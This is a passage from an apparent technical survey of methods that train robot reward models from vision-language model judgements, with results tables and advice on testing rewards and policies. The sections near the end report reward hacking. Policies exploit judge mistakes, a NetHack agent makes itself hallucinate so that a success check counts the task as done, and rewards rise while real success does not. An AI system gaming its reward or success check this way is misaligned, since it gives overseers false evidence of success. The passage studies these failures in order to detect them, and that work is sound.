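| Button Press | 33% | 0% |
| Dial Turn | 3% | 72% |
| Hammer | 9% | 73% |
| Peg Insert | 9% | 15% |
| Average | 37% | 57% |

Grades cost $0.55 per run and comparisons cost $0.79, but that saving is trivial next to the difference in success. Grades probably do worse because they hide partial progress. When the robot has to turn a dial by 180 degrees, for example, a judge with three grades will probably call every position between the start and the goal "average", while a judge comparing two positions can still tell 60 degrees from 120. Ni and colleagues also describe the grades as too coarse for these tasks.

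Adding grades doesn't reliably help. Luu and colleagues tried two, three and four grades on two tasks. Two worked best for Sweep Into, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer-opening task. Four worsened performance on both tasks, and the model sometimes called a successfully opened drawer "bad" or "very bad".

Even the best settings produced many errors. When Luu and colleagues had Gemini grade the images from expert trajectories ten times, its "good" and "bad" labels matched actual success and failure 90% of the time for Sweep Into, but only 65% for the drawer and 67% for football. These figures varied by about four points between repeats, which the researchers take as evidence that the inconsistencies are minor. But steady accuracy doesn't show whether Gemini mislabels the same images each time, which determines whether a robust loss can help. Some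 mismatches may also be harmless, because a model that labels the drawer "good" slightly before it passes the simulator's threshold still puts the images in the right order.

Grades are a reasonable choice when a task has a few stages that are easy to tell apart, and when segments are so long that sending two at once is slow. The evidence favours comparisons for tasks where progress is gradual, such as turning a dial.

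### Ranking several images at once

A ranking is still a relative judgment, but it covers more than two images. Suppose images A, B, C and D show drawers open by 9, 5, 1 and 0 cm, and the judge ranks them in that order. That ranking implies six pairwise labels: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Asking about each pair separately would take six queries and 12 image inputs instead of one query and four.

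The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. If $r_1$ is the predicted reward of the image in first place, $r_2$ of the one in second place, and so on to $r_K$, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

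With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the predicted rewards for A to D are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the three choices have probabilities of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.53, and the whole ranking has a probability of 0.09. If the rewards were all equal, each of the 24 orders would have a probability of 0.04. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability, as it does for pairs.

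The six implied pairs aren't independent, because they come from a single ranking. If the model mistakes the shut drawer for an open one and puts D first, three of the six are wrong. The ranking format also rules out cycles, which hides any inconsistency in the model's judgement.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested rankings of three, four and five images on three Meta-World tasks. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off. The prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, so the judge couldn't abstain. If two images showed equal progress, the reward model would still have trained on a preference between them.

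The program sent the judge four groups of images every 500 steps, for a total of 728 rankings in a run of 100,000 steps. Katkuri and colleagues trained one set of reward models with the Plackett-Luce formula and another by splitting the same rankings into pairs. They compared both with RL-VLM-F and with a simpler method that asks about each pair in a single prompt, also using four pairs per round. The last column adds an average over the tasks:

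| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| Ranking split into pairs, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Ranking split into pairs, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| Ranking split into pairs, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
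| One-prompt pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% | 91% |

Pairwise labels did best on the drawer task, and rankings did best on the other two. But each figure averages only five runs, and results varied widely between runs. On Door Close, for example, RL-VLM-F's success rate ranged from 0% to 95%, so a 15-point lead there is weak evidence that one method is better. The comparison also favours rankings because it uses the best of three list lengths, chosen after seeing the results.

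Surprisingly, the policies were about equally good, even though a round of four-image rankings implied 24 pairwise labels and a round of pairs gave at most four. Forced choices between similar images may have cancelled much of the gain from the extra labels. The Plackett-Luce formula also wasn't clearly better than splitting the ranking into pairs. Its advantage was nominally significant in one of nine comparisons, for five images on Button Press, but not after a correction for the number of tests.

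Which images go into the group may matter more than how many. On the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues reduced the labels to one ranking of three images per round. Success averaged 27% over three runs with random images, and 93% when the program picked images from different stages of the task. Two further runs with random images reached 85% and 80%, so the first three were probably unlucky, but the difference is still large. This result agrees with SPEAR's results on pairs.

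Rankings therefore make the most sense when the number of queries is the main constraint, as with a hosted model that limits requests, and when a program can choose images that clearly differ. They also require a capable model. The small Qwen3-VL model had worked for Wu and colleagues' comparisons but produced no successful policies in preliminary tests of this setup.

### Rewarding progress as well as position

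VLM-AR3L, by Chen and colleagues, learns an absolute and a relative reward using only ordinary pairwise labels from the judge. It trains two networks on these labels. One is a standard reward model that scores a single image. The other encodes two images with the same encoder and predicts which one the judge would prefer.

While the policy trains, the second network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. It gives a reward of 1 for progress, −1 for a step backwards and 0 if it is unsure. The policy trains on an equal mixture of the two rewards:

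$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{absolute}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{relative}}$$

To guard against order effects, the network compares each pair of images in both orders and gives a reward only if the two answers agree. This check also gives ties a reward of 0. When the judge can't choose, the program records the first image as the better one, so the network learns to favour whichever image of such a pair comes first, and its two answers disagree. Performance fell noticeably without the check.

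Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for a relative reward with RingWorld, a task in which the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a loop. No score for single positions can reward every clockwise step, because the score would have to rise all the way round and still return to its starting value. Agents learned the task when trained on the relative reward but failed when trained on the absolute one. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cycles. This is usually harmless, because most cycles in the labels are the judge's mistakes, but in RingWorld the correct preferences form a cycle.

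This flexibility means that if VLM-AR3L's second network wrongly detects progress all the way around a loop, the agent can collect a reward of 1 on every lap. Rewards based on differences in a state's score avoid this risk. Chen and colleagues don't report such loops, and mixing in the absolute reward may discourage them.

On six of the ten test tasks, including the drawer, VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100% success at their best checkpoints. The differences appeared in Minecraft, an open-ended building game, where the judge was right on 76% to 82% of test pairs:

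| Minecraft task | VLM-AR3L | RL-VLM-F | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 85% | 53% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 95% | 50% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 47% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 52% | 29% | 58% |

Each figure comes from three runs, with five test episodes per run using the best checkpoint, so the exact values are uncertain, but the direction is the same on all four tasks. These tasks suit a relative reward because the agent sees only a first-person view, which changes completely when it turns around. Chen and colleagues also found that the absolute reward for the same demonstration shifted considerably during training, while the relative reward stayed steadier.

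The second network also reduces the number of queries. Asking the vision-language model to judge progress at every step would take about 20 times as many. In a test with a small model as the judge, judging every step also produced worse policies than training the network. VLM-AR3L needs no data beyond what RL-VLM-F already collects, so it is worth trying on long tasks with changing views. The extra network seems unnecessary on simple manipulation tasks.

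### Getting more from the same comparison

In CoRe, Ni and colleagues' system that adds a reward written as code to one learned from images, the judge gives a preference between two clips and also scores the frames in each clip for progress. The scores help with credit assignment. The program fills in scores for the frames the judge didn't see and converts them into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 for three frames, for example, become weights of 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. The reward model's loss then has two parts:

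$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha\,D_{KL}(W \,\|\, R)$$

The second part measures how much the distribution of predicted rewards within a clip, $R$, differs from the weights, $W$. The comparison determines which clip gets more total reward, and the scores guide how to divide each clip's reward among its frames.

The scores are mediocre, with an average rank correlation with true progress of 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match). But adding them raised the image reward's average success on seven Meta-World tasks from 42% to 59% with the same 500 labels. Unlike ERL-VLM's grades, the scores don't have to define the reward on their own. The model also produces them in the same query as the preference. For segments longer than one image, adding scores looks like a way to improve results with fewer resources than switching from comparisons to grades.

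CoRe also uses its labels to choose the reward code. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate that its language model writes and keeps the one whose policy completes the task most often. CoRe checks what share of the labelled pairs each candidate puts in the right order, which doesn't require training a policy. Using labels also guards against some shortcuts. In the hammer task, a policy can drive in the nail with the handle and count as successful, but a judge shown the clips can prefer one where the policy uses the hammerhead. Two rounds of this selection raised the code's success rate from 36% to 93% on Sweep Into, but only from 34% to 37% on the hammer task.

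On the seven Meta-World tasks, the full CoRe system averaged 99%, while Eureka averaged 75.5% and the hand-written rewards 99.3%. Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm, 20 times per task. CoRe opened a drawer in 90% of attempts, turned a dial in 70% and used a hammer in 80%, compared with 65%, 45% and 35% for RL-VLM-F.

CoRe picks its initial code by task completion, before any labels exist, so it needs an automatic test of success as well as the positions that the code uses. Where a simulator supplies both, CoRe has the strongest results of the methods in this section. With only a camera, the remaining option is the image reward with its frame scores.

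### Training the policy without a reward model

PLARE, the method that Luu and colleagues tested on stored drawer and plate recordings, keeps the pairwise labels and drops the reward model. It relies on contrastive preference learning, which scores a segment by how likely the policy is to take the recorded actions:

$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking the action at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. These scores replace total rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, which also gains a constant that adjusts the weight of the losing segment. Suppose the judge prefers segment A, but under the current policy A's score is −1.2 and B's is −1.1. Ignoring the constant, the predicted probability of A is 0.48. Training raises this probability by making the actions in A more likely relative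 to those in B. The procedure is supervised learning, with no separate estimate of how good each state is.

On four Meta-World tasks, PLARE averaged 70% success. RL-VLM-F's approach, trained on the same labels, averaged 62%, and plain imitation of the recordings averaged 52%. PLARE's figure uses the best dropout setting for each task (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder to memorise wrong labels). A single setting for all four tasks would have averaged 69%, so per-task tuning explains little of the lead. With correct labels, the same method averaged 78%.

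Ties were worth discarding here. The judge called 36% of the plate-sliding pairs equal, and leaving them out raised success from 51% to 56%.

Dropping the reward model cut training time on the drawer task from 1.3 hours to 0.4, a small reduction next to the ten hours of labelling. The more useful benefit is having fewer parts to tune and no reward model whose errors the policy can exploit.

PLARE depends on good recordings. About 60% of the 100 real episodes were successful, a slightly higher share than in simulation. The method can favour the better actions in the data, but it doesn't produce a reward that a policy could use to practise something new. It also needs the recorded actions, so it can't learn from video alone. PLARE suits a fixed dataset that already contains many successes. If the recordings are mostly failures, or the robot can keep practising, a reward model is more useful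 because it can score unlabelled behaviour.

### Training a dedicated judge

The opposite approach is to keep the reward model and replace the general-purpose judge with a specialized one. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a network only to judge robot videos against an instruction. The network encodes the video and the text with CLIP, combines the encodings, and outputs one score. The video with the higher score is labeled as preferred.

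Because the network scores each video separately, the order of the two videos can't affect the label, and the labels can't form cycles. Scoring 1,000 videos once also gives a label for all 499,500 possible pairs, while the general models in RL-VLM-F and SPEAR need a new query for every pair.

Liu and colleagues built the training data in Meta-World, using a scripted program for each task. Expert videos show the program completing the task with some random variation, medium ones stop halfway through its stages, and random ones show arbitrary movements. A medium drawer video, for example, ends with the gripper on the handle and the drawer still shut. GPT-4V wrote several differently worded instructions for each task. The labels follow automatically from three rules:

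- If both videos and the instruction come from the same task, the more expert video is better.
- If both videos come from one task and the instruction from another, they are equal.
- If only one video comes from the instruction's task, that video is better, even if its movements are random.

The last two rules train the network to use the instruction, but they also let it score well on many training pairs by recognising the scene without judging the movement. Only the first rule covers the comparisons that matter when a policy is learning one task, and with three levels of skill it gives the network little practice at telling two mediocre attempts apart.

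According to Liu and colleagues, the labels are accurate even for tasks and instructions that were not in the training data. The method's value depends on this, because programs can already do the tasks in the training data. They say the method replaces continual labelling for each task with one round of data collection for each domain. A different robot or camera may count as a new domain.

At the prices Ni and colleagues report, 20,000 comparisons by a general model cost about $4, so a dedicated judge is unlikely to pay for itself in one experiment. It makes more sense for a laboratory that trains many policies on the same equipment, or for a robot that needs labels faster than a large model can supply them. The judge still needs to be audited on pairs from the new task, since its training videos contain only scripted and random movement.

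## Testing the learned reward and the policy

An accurate judge doesn't guarantee a good reward model, and a reward model that ranks new pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a policy that completes the task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 pairs whose labels came from the true reward, so the judge made no mistakes. They then trained policies on the learned rewards for a million iterations:

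| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two are the same in front of the face. Behind the head, the signed difference is negative, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves away from the mouth. The test pairs came from the same kind of recording, so they couldn't reveal the error.

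On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher total than the policy trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the failing policy's total was 45.0 and the other policy's was 3.4. The training algorithm had therefore worked, and the learned reward caused the failures.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found a much closer link between accuracy and success. They trained vision-language models to score videos of whole episodes from 1 to 5, and compared versions from different stages of training. Across three simulated tasks, accuracy on held-out episodes correlated at 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies. These reward models ranged from poor to good, whereas all of Tien and colleagues' looked good on test pairs. The policies also started from demonstrations, so they probably stayed closer to behaviour the reward model had seen.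 Low held-out accuracy seems to be a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy seems to be weak evidence that the model will produce a successful policy.

### A test for each stage

The pairs that a person labelled in the audit before training can be used to test both the judge and the reward model, as long as the reward model isn't trained on them. If the judge agrees with the person on 90% of these pairs and the reward model on only 70%, the labels are mostly fine, and the reward model probably had too few of them or its inputs leave out relevant information. If both agree with the person on only 70%, the prompt or the judge is the first thing to fix.

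The second test plots the learned reward along a trajectory that is known to be good, such as a scripted drawer opening. For RL-VLM-F, Yufei Wang and colleagues compared the learned reward with actual progress, such as the distance the drawer had moved, rather than with the hand-written reward, which includes extra terms that help training. They averaged the learned reward over three separately trained models and rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1. A good curve rises and peaks when the task is complete. A long flat stretch or a dip marks a place where the policy might get stuck.

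A good trajectory can't show how the reward treats failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a general reward model for robot videos in three ways and tested each version on new scenes:

| Training data | Correlation of reward with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
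| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The last column is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The attempts were failures, partial successes and full successes at the same task. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation with time hardly changed, so a plot of successful attempts would have shown almost none of the improvement.

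It therefore helps to plot the learned reward for a few failed attempts too, especially ones that go well until near the end. In one of Liang and colleagues' videos, a robot carries a marker to a pen holder but drops it. ROBOMETER's reward falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high.

The third test is whether the policy completes the task, according to something other than the labelling model. A simulator usually has its own success check. On a real robot, a person or a sensor has to decide. In the RoboReward experiments on a real arm, Lee and colleagues ran each policy 20 times per task:

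| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The two models rank in the same order for accuracy on a separate test of real robot videos, where RoboReward was off by 0.67 points on average and Gemini by 0.91. With 20 attempts, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The gap between RoboReward and the person on the toy could easily be due to chance, but the gap between RoboReward and Gemini probably isn't.

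### Succeeding with a reward that fits badly

Ruiqi Wang and colleagues measured how well PRIMT's learned rewards matched the simulator's, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar{r})^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is the learned reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average true reward. They did the same for their rerun of RL-VLM-F:

| Task | PRIMT | RL-VLM-F |
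|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| Stack a cube | 0.78 | −1.50 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | −0.61 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −4.72 |

A negative value means the learned reward fits worse than a constant equal to the average true reward. For door opening, the sum of RL-VLM-F's squared errors was 5.72 times the constant's. A policy can't learn anything from a constant reward, yet RL-VLM-F's policies still reached about half of PRIMT's average performance on the three Meta-World tasks.

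This is possible because $R^2$ penalises many differences that don't matter for training the policy. Suppose the true reward is 0 for 99 steps and 1 on the last, when the drawer opens, while the learned reward rises evenly from 0 to 1. $R^2$ is then about −32, although the learned reward may well be easier to train on. Training requires that good behaviour earn a higher total reward than bad behaviour. The exact size of the reward matters much less, and errors in states the policy never visits do no harm.

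The RL-VLM-F figures also come from a version used in the PRIMT experiments with different inputs and a different prompt from the original, so −4.72 is a poor guide to how the original system performs.

A policy can also succeed when the learned reward is poor, because some tasks need hardly any reward. IQL, the offline algorithm in the dressing experiment, learned from expert recordings to open the drawer every time, even when every step had the same reward. Repeating the training with a constant reward is an easy way to check whether the labels contributed anything.

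### Why reruns of RL-VLM-F disagree

RL-VLM-F originally matched or beat a scripted judge on six of seven tasks. When Wu and colleagues reran it for comparison with SPEAR, the results were much more mixed. These are average success rates over the last tenth of training, from five runs each:

| Task | PEBBLE, scripted labels | Text2Reward | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10.0% | 34.8% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
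| Close a drawer | 88.1% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Press a button | 41.2% | 53.7% | 17.9% | 67.0% |
| Soccer | 91.0% | 8.9% | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Close a door | 73.0% | 99.8% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Open a window | 5.3% | 87.7% | 69.2% | 84.9% |
| Average | 51.4% | 63.4% | 65.1% | 88.9% |

Text2Reward, which has a model write the reward as code and uses no labeled pairs, came within two points of RL-VLM-F's average. SPEAR's lead of nearly 24 points over RL-VLM-F reflects the combined effect of its choice of pairs, its temporary reward written as code and its extra exploration.

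Wu and colleagues' experiments differed from the original RL-VLM-F experiments in several ways. The judge was InternVL3-78B instead of Gemini-Pro, and it abstained on more than half of the drawer pairs. Over a million steps, it received 4,000 queries instead of 10,000. The original experiments also made the robot transparent, centred the camera on the object and started the gripper nearby, and Wu and colleagues don't mention doing any of this. In their formal description, the policy acts on images, while the original policies received exact positions. If the experiments followed that description, the task was even harder.

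The scripted judge's 10% on the drawer is the best clue to what went wrong, because a scripted judge can't misread a picture and so a weak vision-language model can't explain the result. Other reruns of RL-VLM-F did far better on the same task. Ni and colleagues, who kept the transparent robot and the adjusted camera, reached 100%. Katkuri and colleagues reached 92% in only 100,000 steps, and policies trained on the true reward in their setup reached 86%. The setup and the number of labels therefore seem to matter at least as much as the judge, but these papers don't change one condition at a time.

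### A scripted judge is not an upper bound

In the original RL-VLM-F paper, the scripted judge is in theory an upper bound on performance, but RL-VLM-F beat it on Sweep Into, where the hand-written reward includes a term for grasping the cube. Suppose one image shows the robot gripping the cube and another shows the cube slightly closer to the hole, with nothing holding it. The scripted judge may label the first image as better because of the grasping term, even though the second shows more progress on the task.

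Even when every label is correct, there can also be too few of them. The original PEBBLE experiments used 50,000 labels of ten-step segments to learn to open the drawer. Wu and colleagues' schedule would supply about 4,000 labels in a million steps, so their 51.4% average for PEBBLE reflects a small label budget and doesn't establish an upper limit for training with correct labels.

Training directly on the hand-written reward doesn't depend on a labelling budget, but the resulting performance isn't an upper limit. *MARVL* (2026) reports that rewards guided by a vision-language model did better than the benchmark's own reward on several of eight Meta-World tasks. The most useful comparison includes the hand-written reward, scripted labels with the same labelling budget, and a constant reward, all with the same starting positions and policy inputs.

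### How a policy finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a robot has to place a cube on a red mark, and a single camera faces the table. If the gripper holds the cube in the air between the camera and the mark, the picture shows the cube covering the mark. A judge might rate that picture as highly as one of a finished placement.

Early in training, perhaps one picture in 1,000 shows the cube held in front of the camera. A judge that misreads all of these pictures but makes no other mistakes would still be right on at least 99.8% of random pairs. But holding the cube there may be easier than placing it, and it earns as much reward. The policy therefore does it more and more often, until most new pictures show the one situation the judge gets wrong. The judge's average error rate from before training is a poor guide to its error rate on these later pictures.

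New labels can correct some of these errors. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the labels were right, but the reward model generalized wrongly from them. A few labelled pairs with the spoon behind the head would have corrected this. With the cube, the judge is wrong, so more labels from the same judge would only make the reward model more confident in the error.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no classification of success as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five runs. The vision-language model often classified an attempt as successful when the arm had only picked up the nut.

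Their remedy is to improve the wording of the task before training. A second vision-language model proposes new instructions, and a program tests each one on clips cut from 3 to 10 demonstrations. The score for an instruction is

$$\text{share of unfinished clips recognised} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips recognised}$$

False successes count far more than missed ones in the score because the policy learns to repeat whatever earns reward, while a missed success mostly slows learning. An instruction that makes the model answer "no" every time still scores 1 out of 1.01, so the program repeats the search from different starting points and keeps the best result. Policies trained with the improved instructions did better across several simulated tasks.

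Liang and colleagues saw a similar problem on a real robot arm, where RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The program also used that score to end episodes, so it stopped them early and reinforced the mistake. Success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with ROBOMETER. On a two-stage task, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward and reached 70% with ROBOMETER.

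Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent trained with Motif, the NetHack system whose reward came from a language model's preferences, exploited a flaw in the success check. In the task of finding the Oracle, the agent learned to make itself hallucinate. Hallucination in NetHack changes how other characters look, so something else can look like the Oracle, and the game counted this as completing the task. The 30% success rate on that task therefore overstates how often the agent found the Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes such hallucinations among 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions.

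The nut and wrong-object cases used direct scores, and Motif's agent exploited the game's own check, so none of these policies exploited a reward model trained only on a vision-language model's pairwise labels. But such a reward model can learn the vision-language model's errors and add its own, so it is reasonable to expect policies to exploit it too.

Wu and colleagues' results contain one possible sign of it. Between the middle and the end of training, RL-VLM-F's success rate fell from 88% to 75% on the soccer task and from 81% to 69% on the window task. But PEBBLE, whose labels were correct, also fell from 91% to 73% on closing the door. Ordinary training instability could explain all three declines.

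### Checks while the policy trains

The simplest check is to plot the learned reward and an independent measure of success on the same graph. If the reward keeps rising while success stays flat or falls, training should stop until someone has watched the episodes.

A person should watch the policy's highest-scoring recordings. A random sample mostly shows typical behaviour, but recordings in which the policy exploits an error in the reward will be near the top. Watching twenty 30-second recordings takes ten minutes. The person can also compare the policy's total reward with that of a demonstration known to complete the task. If a policy that fails the task scores higher than the demonstration, the reward is wrong.

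A second camera helps when the first view could be misleading. In the cube example, a side view would show the gap between the cube and the table. *RMTL* (2026) combines several views in the reward, which should reduce the reward a policy can get from tricks that work from only one angle. At least one view should still stay out of training, because the policy can also learn to exploit the combined views.

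A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 real robot episodes and found that each model's accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. On one group of videos, Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.40 points on the five-point scale and GPT-5 by 1.17. On another, Gemini 3 Pro was off by 1.49. Newer models may be more accurate, but a disagreement between two of them is still a good reason to look at an episode. Agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right, since both models may misread the same camera angle.

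Rewording the task is an easier way to test a learned reward than adding a judge. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes vision-language reward models that give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory when the instruction is paraphrased. If the same recording gets different verdicts for "open the drawer" and "pull the drawer out", the reward depends on wording that shouldn't matter.

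Finally, a person should label fresh pairs of episodes from the current policy, perhaps 50 at a time. Some pairs should show two recent episodes, and others should compare a recent high-scoring episode with an older success. If the judge gets these pairs right and the reward model doesn't, the program can add the judge's labels to the training data. If the judge gets them wrong, the prompt, the camera or the judge model has to change first.

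### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests use short tasks with a single goal. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work. So do Yufei Wang and colleagues, who suggest splitting them into shorter ones, as Liang and colleagues did with their two-stage task. Every split adds a decision about when a stage is complete. If each decision is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, five decisions will all be right only 59% of the time. *Large Reward Models* (2026) tested rewards from a specialised vision-language model on long tasks outside the model's training data. The rewards improved policies that had first learned by imitation, but did not match rewards based on privileged state.

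Success rates are also a poor measure of safety, since a drawer the robot wrenches open counts the same as one it opens gently. On real robots, the safeguards were separate from the learned reward and the labels used to train it. Wu and colleagues limited where the arm could move and penalised blocked movements. When PRIMT's policies ran on a real arm, a program discarded any action that turned or accelerated too sharply. An evaluation should report peak force, collisions and dropped objects alongside success, preferably with such safeguards switched off in simulation to show what the policy itself has learned.

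Few of the experiments measure whether people like the resulting behavior. PRIMT's comparison with human feedback, for example, used scripted labels. Such labels can show that a model agrees with a formula, but people may care about speed, noise or how close a robot arm comes to them. The direct test is to have people compare recordings of the finished policies without knowing which method produced each one.

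A task sentence also leaves out most of what people take for granted. "Open the drawer" doesn't mention the glass of water on top. If the benchmark scene contains no glass, neither the labels nor the success rate can show whether the robot would knock one over. A test could put a glass there and count spills, first with the original sentence and then with one that mentions the glass.
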